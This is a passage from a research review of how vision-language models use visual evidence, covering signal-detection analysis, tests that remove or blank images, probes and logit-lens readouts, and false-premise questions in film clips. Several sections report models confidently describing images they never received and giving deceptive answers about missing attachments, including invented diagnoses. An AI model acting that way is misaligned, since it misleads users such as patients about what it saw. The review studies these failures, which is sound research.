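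Averaging over the original and edited images would have hidden this. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.1% on the illusions, but Haiku was right on 45.5% of the originals and 50.7% of the edited versions.

Sun and colleagues next told the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only what was visible. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy on edited images rose from 2.0% to 66.0%. They conclude that GPT-5 already had enough visual capability and that the instruction suppressed its memory. But accuracy on the original images fell from 98.4% to 14.1%, and the average of the two accuracies fell from 50% to 40%. A model that switched from nearly always answering "same" to mostly answering "different" would show this pattern without seeing any better.

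The change therefore looks more like a shifted criterion than improved sensitivity. The scores can't distinguish the two, because a wrong pair may contain one "same" and one "different". With separate rates of "different" answers for the original and edited images, one could calculate d′. The pictures without misleading surroundings give better evidence of GPT-5's visual ability. With the same instruction, GPT-5 was right on all the equal pairs and 65.4% of the unequal ones, which a preference for either answer can't explain.

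### Does a stated base rate leave sensitivity unchanged?

Using d′ and c to interpret models assumes that a reason to favour one answer changes c but not d′. Laubrock (2026) tested this assumption in *Represented but misread*, using text instead of images. Six open-weight language models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and told it that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI.

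Many of the models gave nearly every text the same answer. Laubrock therefore calculated d′ from the difference between the log probabilities the models assigned to "AI" and "human" for each text. This difference can vary even when the answer doesn't, so it allows a full ROC curve. The same method could show whether a VLM that always answers "yes" still makes "yes" more probable relative to "no" when the object is present.

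Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the criterion, c, by 1.19 on average and changed d′ by 0.14. The criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward "AI". In the other 24, a change would have been hard to detect because the model gave almost every text the same answer under both statements. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but their 95% confidence intervals excluded zero in 28 comparisons, and only about four would be expected by chance. The assumption that d′ stays fixed is therefore a good approximation, but a small difference in d′ between two prompts needn't mean that the model uses more evidence under one of them.

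The order of the options also affected the answers. Before post-training, OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages with one order and for none with the other. On average, changing the order moved the criterion c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. A model's criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. The same is probably true of the criteria in the portrait study, where Kim and colleagues used one fixed instruction.

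Laubrock also compared the models' shifts with that of an ideal observer, whose log odds would rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Before post-training, the models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, much as people usually move their criterion too little. After post-training, five of the six shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93. The size of this overreaction varied with the wording, and some of it reflects a general tendency of post-trained models to give more extreme probabilities. It still suggests that a casual remark about how common something is could strongly affect an assistant's report. The numbers may differ for VLMs, but an experimenter could easily repeat the test on them by stating how many of a set of images contain a lamp.

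### What answers alone can establish

If a model reliably succeeds in one format, and couldn't have done so by guessing, eliminating implausible options or relying on its language prior, then it had the evidence needed for that task. This can rule out an encoding failure when the model gets another question about the same evidence wrong. If the image comes before the question, the visual tokens are identical for both questions, so the evidence that supports the correct answer was also present when the model gave the wrong one.

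The inference is weaker when the question comes before the image, as it did in the LLaVA experiment. The hidden states of the visual tokens can then depend on the question, so asking the model to choose between a lamp and a dog might make the dog easier to detect. A correct answer would still show that the model can extract the evidence from the picture, but not that its hidden states contained the same evidence during the yes-or-no question.

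Failure is harder to interpret, because no experimenter can try every possible question. The models Laubrock tested did poorly at recognising AI-written chat messages, and some remained below chance with three different prompts. Yet probes on the models' hidden states could separate the AI-written messages from the others, with a median d′ of 1.35. When Laubrock placed 16 labelled examples before each message, the answers improved reliably in 8 of 11 cases. The version of Gemma 3 4B without post-training went from a d′ of −0.21 to 0.48. A researcher who had stopped after the first three prompts might have concluded that this model couldn't tell the messages apart.

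## Tests that remove or replace the image

Suppose a VLM looks at a photograph of a junction and reports that the traffic light is red. The experimenter asks the same question again without the photograph, and the model still answers "red". The photograph made no difference to that answer, but a test of accuracy alone would not show this, because it would mark the answer correct if the light was red.

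A model that gives the same answer without the picture may still have used the picture when it had one. It might get "yellow" from a photograph of a banana, and get the same answer from its language prior when the photograph is missing. A stricter test replaces the picture with one that calls for a different answer, such as a photograph of a green banana.

The answer can also stay the same while the support for it weakens. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) edited photographs from POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is present. When they blacked out the object, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered yes 90% of the time, compared with 96% for the original photographs. But the models' log probability for "yes" fell relative to "no", so the object had contributed to the answers even though removing it rarely changed them.

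A black silhouette can still reveal an object by its shape. Covering the whole rectangle around the object reduced Qwen3-VL-32B's yes rate to 74%. Replacing the object with an unrelated one made "no" the correct answer every time, but Qwen still answered yes 35% of the time and LLaVA-1.5-7B 63%. Lan and colleagues attribute the remaining yes answers to the rest of the scene, since a baseball field, for example, makes a glove likely. A bias toward yes could also contribute, especially in LLaVA.

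Results can also depend on what replaces the image. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" to the possible answers, Qwen3-VL-32B almost never chose it when there was no image, but chose it for 5% of pictures that were three-quarters black and 81% of pictures that were three-quarters noise.

### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and gave them to models without the images. The question set, Phantom-0, covers 20 categories, from medicine to satellite pictures. The researchers define a mirage as an answer that describes the absent image without expressing doubt. Every frontier model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average.

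The descriptions were often very specific, but the details were invented, as in Anton's syndrome. Gemini-3-Pro supplied a Texas licence plate number. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

GPT-5 also judged the answers. Its prompt began with an instruction to look for any sign of uncertainty, but the final question was only whether the answer mentioned a missing or needed image. GPT-5 could therefore have counted a hedged description either way.

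The rates depended heavily on the prompt. When it included an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models produced fewer mirages in the companies' chat interfaces than through the API, but adding a line that announced one attachment removed this advantage. That line is false, but it gives a model some reason to answer as if an image were present. The same situation would arise if software announced an image and then lost it.

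Asadi and colleagues also used the attachment line when they asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of absent medical image, 200 times each. The model diagnosed some disease much more often than it gave a "normal" result, and its diagnoses included urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. The researchers call this a bias toward pathology, but the prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have made the model more likely to name a disease. Under either explanation, a patient whose photograph fails to upload faces the same danger.

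### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard tests of visual understanding and calculated a mirage score for each of four models:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. This overstates how much they could infer from the text, because guessing alone earns some points. The table removes the score expected from guessing, using the counts of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues report for three of the tests and assuming four options per question in MMMU-Pro and five in the other two.

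| Model | Test | With images | Without images | Accuracy kept | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
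| Gemini-3-Pro | MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

Asadi and colleagues say that in every case the models' scores without images were larger than the gains from adding them. This is not true of the Gemini-3-Pro counts for the two biomedical tests. On MicroVQA, for example, the model scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Still, a quarter or more of the above-chance accuracy remained without images in every row, even on MMMU-Pro, whose designers tried to filter out questions that text-only models could solve.

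Some of this accuracy may come from training data that contained the test questions. The prompts named the test, and Asadi and colleagues found that naming it raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. Patterns in how people write questions and wrong options can also help a model answer correctly without the image.

To test how well a model could score using only such regularities, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On test questions that had never been public, it beat the frontier VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it had trained on the same kind of questions, this result is little evidence of medical ability, but it does show that a model can do well on the test without seeing the images. It is still unknown whether the VLMs used the same clues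 when they had the X-rays.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in each of three tests. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This suggests that the filtered questions also test how well a model avoids relying on what it would guess without the image, because the filter removes questions where that guess is right and keeps those where it is wrong. The researchers recommend using the filtered scores only to compare models included in the filtering.

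### What happens when the model is told to guess

In a further experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without this notice in 23 subjects, higher with it in five, and the same in two. The researchers infer that the model exploits hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if an image were present, but reasons more conservatively from the text when told to guess.

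Neither condition included an image, so the fall can't come from a loss of visual evidence. The added sentences must have changed how the model used the text. Test designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image, and because of this effect they will probably miss some of those questions.

The experiment doesn't show that GPT-5.1 had failed to register the missing image before the notice. The model may have registered it and answered anyway because the prompt required one of the options. The notice stated that the image was gone and asked for both a guess and a written reason, while the rest of the prompt still told the model to answer from the image. Any of these could have lowered accuracy. An experimenter could separate them by announcing the missing image without mentioning a guess, and by asking for a best guess with the image present. Asking GPT-5.1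 directly whether it had received an image would also help.

### Developers' own tests

OpenAI ran a similar test for its GPT-5 system card, the safety report on the model. It removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often the responses were deceptive. The rate was 87% for the older model o3 and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content, including missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete the task.

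GPT-5 had a mirage rate above 60% in Asadi and colleagues' experiment, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's result. Many questions about charts ask for a particular value, which is hard to invent convincingly, whereas a model asked to identify a bird can plausibly name almost any bird. OpenAI's test also closely resembles the training, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of question. Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT models with reasoning both on and off, and they counted every confident description as a mirage, while OpenAI counted responses classified as deceptive.

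The improvement did not last in GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 attempted to answer 88.8% of the chart questions with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes the increase to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the output rules over reporting that the image was missing. A rule that allows only a number works like a forced choice, because it leaves no permitted way to report a missing image. With more lenient rules, GPT-5.2 still attempted 54% of the questions and GPT-5.1 attempted 34.1%, so the strict rules explain only part of the difference.

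Over the same period, the rate of deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A model can evidently become more reliable in general use while getting worse at noticing or reporting a missing image.

Comparable figures from 2026 are hard to find. The baseline safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimate deception from a representative sample of user conversations and include no separate missing-image test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder. Because that set combines missing images with other missing material, its results would not be directly comparable with OpenAI's.

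All these rates also leave out false alarms, so a model that denied receiving an image every time would score perfectly.

### Three tests with a black picture

Hong and Quan tried to find the stage at which a model's use of an image fails. They asked nine open-weight VLMs 1,000 questions each about photographs, then replaced each photograph with a black picture of the same size. Their Tri-Layer framework applies three tests in sequence to each of the 9,000 model-question pairs.

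The first score, Latent Anomaly Detection (LAD), measures whether the black picture makes statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable. S(a) is the average log probability per token of such a statement a, and LAD is the largest increase among a fixed set of them:

LAD = max over a of [S(a | black picture, question) − S(a | photograph, question)]

A pair passes if LAD exceeds 1.5, which means that the average token becomes about 4.5 times as probable.

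The Visual Necessity Score (VNS) measures how far the probabilities of the next word move when the picture turns black:

VNS = Σ P(word | photograph) · ln[P(word | photograph) / P(word | black picture)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and Hong and Quan average it over the 30% of answer positions where it is largest. A pair passes if the average exceeds 1.0, which is a demanding threshold. If the probabilities of "red" and "green" were 80% and 20% with the photograph and 50% each with the black picture, the score for that word would be only 0.19.

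The last test checks how the model responds to a black picture. The model either refuses to answer, for example by pointing out that the picture is black, or answers as if it had seen something. A third score, the Competition Score (CS), measures how much more probable the model's own answer is than the best refusal statement.

Pairs that fail the LAD test count as perceptual blindness, and those that pass it but fail the VNS test count as language shortcuts. If a pair passes both, Hong and Quan call a committed answer "visual sycophancy" and a refusal "robust refusal". No user pressures the model in this test, so "sycophancy" means only that the model gives the kind of answer a user would expect.

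| Model | Accuracy with photographs | Perceptual blindness | Language shortcut | Visual sycophancy | Robust refusal | Visual sycophancy before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 0.1% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
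| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 42.8% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 0.1% | 32.0% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 5.3% | 14.8% | 71.8% | 8.1% | 79.9% |
| All nine models | 71.3% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 28.1% | 47.8% | 75.9% |

The black picture made statements about blackness much more probable in both Qwen3-VL-32B and Pixtral, but Pixtral committed to an answer for 91.0% of the black pictures across all four categories, while Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 1.1%. A model's accuracy with photographs poorly predicts how often it commits to an answer when shown a black picture. Molmo2-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are about equally accurate with photographs, yet they committed to answers for 99.4% and 45.8% of the black pictures, respectively.

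Some of the category names are stronger than the test results support. Of the 1,672 pairs labelled as language shortcuts, 505 were refusals, which hardly count as answers from a language prior. Some committed answers are reasonable, since "no" is correct when a model is asked whether a black picture contains a dog.

Model size has no consistent effect on fabrication in Hong and Quan's results, although they report that larger models of the same generation fabricate answers more often. The total share of committed answers rose from 45.8% to 76.4% between the 11-billion- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2-Vision, but fell with size from 45.8% to 40.4% in Qwen2.5-VL. The category of visual sycophancy grew with size in both, from 34.3% to 48.0% in Llama and from 25.5% to 40.1% in Qwen2.5-VL. It grew in Qwen2.5-VL because the larger model had far fewer language shortcuts. The newer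 Qwen3-VL models rarely fabricated at either size. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in post-training explains the improvement, but they can't separate it from other changes between the generations.

### The refusals that counted as sycophancy

Earlier versions of the paper reported visual sycophancy in 75.9% of pairs and robust refusal in none. Hong and Quan had applied the sycophancy label whenever the Competition Score was positive, meaning that the model's own answer was more probable than the best refusal statement on the list. Many answers to black pictures were refusals in the model's own words, but Hong and Quan had assumed that any such answer must be invented. Since a model picks the most probable word at each step, its own wording is nearly always more probable than a fixed sentence, and the score was positive for 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs that had passed the first two tests.

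The mistake caused 4,299 refusals to be mislabeled as visual sycophancy. The effect was most obvious for Qwen3-VL-32B, which received the label for 98.9% of its pairs although it had invented an answer in only 1.1%. The corrected version withdraws the claim that visual sycophancy dominates. Across the nine models, the correction also changed the rank correlation between accuracy and visual sycophancy from +0.60 to −0.65, meaning that more accurate models tend to show less of it.

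The correction also casts doubt on Hong and Quan's explanation of one failed retraining attempt. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its responses to photographs over its responses to black pictures, using examples that the old rule labelled as sycophancy. After training, it gave a definite answer for 99.7% of black pictures, up from 45.8%. Hong and Quan say that the model memorised the preferred text. A simpler explanation is that many of the responses it was trained to avoid were refusals. In the main test, about two-thirds of the pairs that the old rule labelled as sycophancy for this model involved refusals.

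### Registering a blank picture and holding the right answer

Hong and Quan also trained probes to tell from a model's hidden states whether the picture was black. At the best layer, the probes were right at least 99% of the time in all nine models, including Molmo2-4B. Its "perceptual blindness" therefore can't mean that black pictures and photographs produced the same hidden states. This test is easy, though, because black pictures are all alike and differ sharply from every photograph, so a probe only has to recognise one unusual input.

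The probe also does not show that a model uses this difference or could report it. LAD does show that a statement about the blackness becomes more probable. But a six-token statement that only just passes the test could rise from a probability of one in 100 million to about one in 12,000 and still never appear. Two people who read a sample of the answers found no sign of the black picture in 20 of the 25 cases of visual sycophancy on which they agreed. An experimenter could find out whether Pixtral can report what it registers by asking it whether the picture is black. If Pixtral reliably said yes to black pictures and no to photographs, its invented answers would be misreports about having seen something.

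Answering "red" to a black picture still wouldn't be a misreport about a traffic light. The picture contains no lamp, so the model's hidden states can't hold evidence that the lamp is green. Conversely, a model could refuse to answer about every black picture and still fail to encode a small lamp in a real photograph. The 28.1% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often models hold the right answer and fail to use it. Hong and Quan accept this limit in their corrected version, claiming only that the models register the blank picture.

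### Probing answers that would have been the same without the image

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the hidden states of models that were given an image, to see whether those states could show when an answer didn't come from the image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if, without the image, the model gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if it said it couldn't answer. As the banana example shows, a mirage-like answer may still have come from the image.

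The wording of a question could reveal the label, so the researchers had another model rephrase each question four times. Sometimes one phrasing led to a mirage-like answer and another did not, even with the same image and meaning. Probes trained on such pairs identified the label with 72.2% accuracy in Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% in Qwen3-VL-32B (chance is 50%). A simple classifier that used only the words of the answers reached 64.9% and 52.2%. The hidden states therefore seem to contain a little information about the label beyond the wording of the answers.

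Another kind of probe reached up to 98% using the difference between the hidden states with and without the image. This result is easy to over-interpret because the researchers averaged hidden states over the words of the answer, and the label depends on how similar the two answers are. If each run included its own answer, the probe could succeed just by detecting that one answer was a refusal.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come from either "textual biases", where the model answers from the question alone, or "spurious images", where it builds a false visual representation and answers from that. They base this mainly on VQA-RAD, a set of medical-scan questions on which the probes usually worked best. Nearly all the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers seemed to require the image, compared with about half in the other two tests. In Ovis2.5-2B, the text of a VQA-RAD question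 also made the right answer less probable on average, so the text alone gave the model little help.

If a mixture of two causes had made the other tests harder to probe, training only on questions that require the image should have raised accuracy, but it stayed between 58% and 61%. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that people and models may need an image for different things, and they present the two causes as a hypothesis. To confirm that a model builds a spurious image, researchers would have to find the image's content, such as a shadow on a healthy lung, in the hidden states and show that removing it changes the answer.

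## Reading visual evidence out of internal states

When a model calls a red light green, its hidden states may still encode that the light is red. The two main ways to check are to train a probe on labelled examples, or to apply the model's output matrix to a middle layer and see which words score highest.

### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for red lights, a researcher runs the model on photographs of junctions, half with a red light and half with a green one, and saves the hidden state h at one layer and position. The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

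P(red | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each of the thousands of numbers in the hidden state by its weight in w, adds the results and the constant b, and uses σ to convert the total to a probability. Training the probe adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the model unchanged. With so many weights, a probe can fit a few hundred photographs perfectly by chance, so only its accuracy on new photographs is meaningful.

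A probe can score well on new photographs without detecting what it was trained to detect. Cars brake at red lights, so a probe for red traffic lights may have learned to detect brake lights instead. Researchers use several controls to test for this.

One control is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and check that its accuracy on new images falls to chance. Probes nearly always pass this test, because they can't predict randomly assigned labels for new images. *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a more demanding control for grammar probes. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well on new sentences by memorising each word's label. A probe that does nearly as well with the random labels as with the real ones may have memorised the real ones too. For a colour probe, a researcher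 could label every bus "blue" and every chair "red", whatever their true colours. A probe that learns these labels easily might also have learned to predict the true colours from object type.

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the wording of the question instead of the model's hidden states. Its accuracy shows how well the answer can be predicted without visual evidence. Researchers can also hold out a category, for example by training the probe on seven colours and testing it on an eighth. Success on the eighth suggests the probe learned how the model encodes colour in general.

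Probes are usually simple because a powerful classifier could extract the lamp's colour directly from the photograph's pixels, which already contain all the evidence. If it took a large network to extract the colour from a hidden state, the result would mostly reflect that network's own computation rather than the model's.

The logit lens needs no training. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last one:

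logits at layer l = W_out · norm(h_l)

Here W_out is the model's output matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies first. When Veikherman and colleagues applied the lens to the visual tokens of a plate, the early layers gave nothing meaningful, but the top words from the middle layers onward included "plate", "white" and "round". The lens isn't trained on labels, so it can't learn shortcuts from them. However, it can miss information that a layer stores in a different form from the one the model uses for output.

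### Encoders that do better than the models built on them

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared VLMs with their own image encoders on six tasks that depend heavily on vision. One task was to choose which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. The VLMs often fell to near chance, far below the accuracy achievable from the encoders' features, and their choices resembled the ones they made without the image.

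Fu and colleagues found that probes on the visual representations at every layer of the language model did about as well as the encoder, which suggests that the visual information did not degrade much on its way through. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. They conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations.

The comparison gives the encoder one advantage, because the researcher chooses how to turn its features into an answer, for example by picking the point whose features best match those of the reference. A VLM has to infer from the question that it should match the points, and then connect the result to an answer letter. A VLM's score near chance could come from failing at either step.

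In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced information through the model in more detail. They trained linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, the projection and the language model, then compared the probes' results with the model's written answers. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Task | Encoder probe | Projection probe | Language-model probe | Written answer | Chance |
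|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 6.6% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

For dog breeds, almost all of the loss occurs after the projection. Even a trained probe could recover little from the response tokens, so the evidence was not available at the output for the model to report. This is compatible with Fu and colleagues' results, which came from probing the visual representations instead.

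The probes were trained on labelled photographs of the same breeds, whereas LLaVA had to rely on what it had already learned about which name goes with which kind of dog. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. The model may encode the visual differences between breeds without having learned their names. This would count as a use failure, since the visual evidence is present, but better retrieval of that evidence would not fix it.

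CLIP, the kind of encoder LLaVA uses, provides further evidence that doesn't depend on a trained probe. It has its own text encoder, so it can classify a picture by finding the breed name that matches it best, and it classified 84% of the dogs correctly. The visual features were therefore good enough to identify most of the dogs' breeds, at least for a system that had learned to match them with names.

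In the last row of the table, unlike the others, the written answers scored higher than the probe. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, the probe on the projection scored 49.0% and the written answers 74.0%. A language model given no image scored 25.6%, so the wording of the questions can't explain the difference. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses information about spatial arrangement and that LLaVA's language model partly makes up for it. But the language model gets all its information about the picture through the projection, so the spatial information must have been in the projection's output, and the probe failed to detect it.

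The probe likely failed for two reasons. It received the average of all the patches, which discards much of the information about where things are. It also never received the question. If a dog is to the left of a cat, the correct answer is "left" for the dog and "right" for the cat, but nothing in the probe's input indicated which animal the question was about. A probe that could detect only whether the two objects were side by side or one above the other would score 50%, close to what all the encoder probes scored. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the encoder failed to encode the spatial relation.

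Chandhok and colleagues also ran the shuffled-label control. On LLaVA-NeXT's encoder, the probe scored 4.7% for dog breeds and 25.4% for spatial arrangement, both close to chance. The control does not address the problem with the spatial results, which is that the probe recovered too little information.

### Estimating how many errors are use failures

Veikherman and colleagues used probes to estimate μ, the share of errors that are use failures. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of an object in everyday photographs. The photographs contained more than 17 objects on average. The prompt listed the permitted answers: 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

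The VELens probe combines the logit lens with a small classifier. It applies the lens to each visual token inside a box around the object and ranks every word in the vocabulary. The score for "red" is the share of the other colour words that rank below it. Suppose "red" is 40th, "orange" is 25th and the other nine colours are lower. "Red" ranks above nine of the ten other colours, so it scores 0.9, even though 39 words in the vocabulary rank above it.

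Averaging over the box gives one score per layer, and a logistic regression predicts from these scores whether there is evidence for "red". A second probe checks whether the internal states distinguish the object's region from the rest of the picture. An error counts as a use failure only if both probes are positive.

The best combination of probes had an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. The rank-based scores also beat the alternatives on held-out values, such as a colour that was missing from the training data. The question's wording can't influence the scores for colour, material and shape, because the image comes before the question in both models.

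VELens found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These figures are estimates of μ, but a probe can miss evidence or detect it where there is none. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues calculated bounds by editing the images. They made the object less clear by adding noise to it, and clearer by blurring everything around it.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the probe finds no evidence in 20 of them. After the researchers add noise to all 100 images, the probe finds none in 50. Assume that when evidence is absent, the probe finds none at least as often as on the noisy images, which is half the time. If more than 40 errors lacked evidence, the probe would have found none in more than 20. So at most 40 errors are encoding failures and at least 60 are use failures.

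The upper bound works the same way. Suppose the probe finds evidence in 90 of the clearer images, and assume that it detects evidence at least that often when evidence is truly present. It found evidence in 80 of the original errors, so at most 80/0.9, or about 89, can be use failures. In general,

1 − P(none found | original)/P(none found | noisy) ≤ μ ≤ P(found | original)/P(found | clearer)

where all the probabilities refer to the images that the model originally got wrong.

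The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bounds are less informative because blurring the surroundings had little effect. It raised LLaVA's detection rate only to 88.8%.

### How far to trust the bounds

The lower bound rises as the researchers add more noise, because the probe detects evidence less often. As noise increased from none to 90%, the share of LLaVA errors with detected evidence fell from 86.5% (slightly above the main estimate) to 10.4%. At 90% noise, LLaVA's lower bound would have been about 83%. Veikherman and colleagues' choice of 30% was cautious because the object was still recognisable at that level.

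It is less clear that real encoding failures look like those caused by image noise. Noise can push hidden states into unusual patterns that favour no colour. A small, distant lamp might instead produce ordinary-looking hidden states in which the language model has filled in a likely colour. The visual tokens of a banana could favour "yellow" because bananas usually are yellow, and the probe would register this as visual evidence. Recolouring the banana would test for this, but adding noise does not, since it hides the banana along with its colour. The tests with blue bananas suggest that models do encode unusual colours, but those tests used different models and methods.

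The conclusion that most errors are use failures is quite robust for LLaVA, but for Qwen it depends more on the assumption that the probe rarely detects evidence that isn't there. The probe found no evidence in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. Even if it falsely detected evidence in two-thirds of the errors that had none, more than half of all LLaVA's errors would still be use failures. For Qwen, the probe found no evidence in 30% of errors. If it falsely detected evidence in 40% of the errors that had none, we could no longer conclude that most were use failures.

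The bounds also do not account for the probe's task being easier than the model's. The researchers told the probe where the object was, while the model had to find it among many others. This need not make the estimate wrong, because a model that fails to find the object has failed to use the evidence. But a positive result could come from a model that looked in the wrong place.

The short list of answers also helped the probe. The model's prompt included the same list, but the model had to choose one answer. To classify an error, the researchers checked the probe's result only for the correct answer. If the lamp's visual tokens supported "red" and "orange" about equally, the probe could give a positive result for both, and a model that chose "orange" would be recorded as having failed to use its evidence. Comparing the probe's scores for the correct answer and the model's answer would be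 a stricter test.

Some of the errors may also come from the labels. To keep the lists short, Veikherman and colleagues merged similar descriptions, so that beige counts as white and an octagonal object counts as triangular. A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is then marked wrong, while a probe trained on these labels can learn the convention. Octagonal objects are probably rare, but many household objects are beige. LLaVA got about 39% of the questions wrong, and it would be useful to know how many of those answers a person would accept.

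These concerns make the exact percentages uncertain, but only a large combined effect would reverse the finding that LLaVA's visual tokens usually contain evidence for the answer it missed. The finding covers simple properties of single objects in two fairly small models. Veikherman and colleagues note that questions about counting or the relation between two objects would need a different probe.

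### False premises in films

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that process video, sound and text can detect when a question contradicts the video or sound. They used 500 film clips and wrote two versions of each question. For example, one version asks about the moment when a man faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt, and the other calls the shirt blue. The answer options always include "The visual detail in the question is incorrect" and a matching option for sound.

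Seven of the eight open models rejected between 6.6% and 16.2% of the false visual premises, yet probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt identified these premises with up to 86% accuracy. Rejection rate and probe accuracy measure different things, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The 86% comes from a test in which two-thirds of the questions had true premises, so a probe that always answered "true" would score 67%. When Nguyen and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false visual premises, the probes scored between 78.8% and 83.4%, excluding one model discussed below. A model's rejection rate, however, also depends on its criterion for rejecting a premise, so a model with a strict criterion could detect false premises well and still reject few of them.

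Another of their experiments helps to separate these possibilities. They asked the models directly whether the description was accurate, and reported how often each model was right about true and false premises, which is enough to calculate d′. The table gives the range across the same seven models. The classifiers' d′ values are calculated from their accuracies, assuming the classifiers had no bias.

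| Basis for the judgement of visual premises | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer when asked directly | 50.1–60.6% | 0.01–0.55 |
| The words of the question alone | 73.4% | 1.25 |
| Hidden states, after removing what the text predicts | 76.7–80.7% | 1.46–1.73 |
| Hidden states | 78.8–83.4% | 1.60–1.94 |

Video-SALMONN-2 accepted most of the false descriptions. OmniVinci called many more descriptions false, but neither model separated true descriptions from false ones well. A strict criterion therefore can't explain the low d′ of their answers.

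The second row, however, changes how we should read the others, because a classifier that weighed only the words in the question, without any clip, was right 73.4% of the time. Another language model wrote the questions, and it seems to have repeated certain patterns. In all three visual examples printed in the paper, the false colour is blue, and the prompt used to generate the questions also gave a change from red to blue as its example. A probe trained on hundreds of such questions can learn that blue is often the false colour. A model that receives one question at a time has no reason to assume this, so it should hardly count as a failure when the model doesn't use the pattern.

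Nguyen and colleagues identified the directions in the hidden states that predict the meaning of the question's text, removed them, and retrained the probes. The new probes were still 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the word-based classifier. This margin, rather than the full 86%, is the evidence that the hidden states contain information about a conflict with the video.

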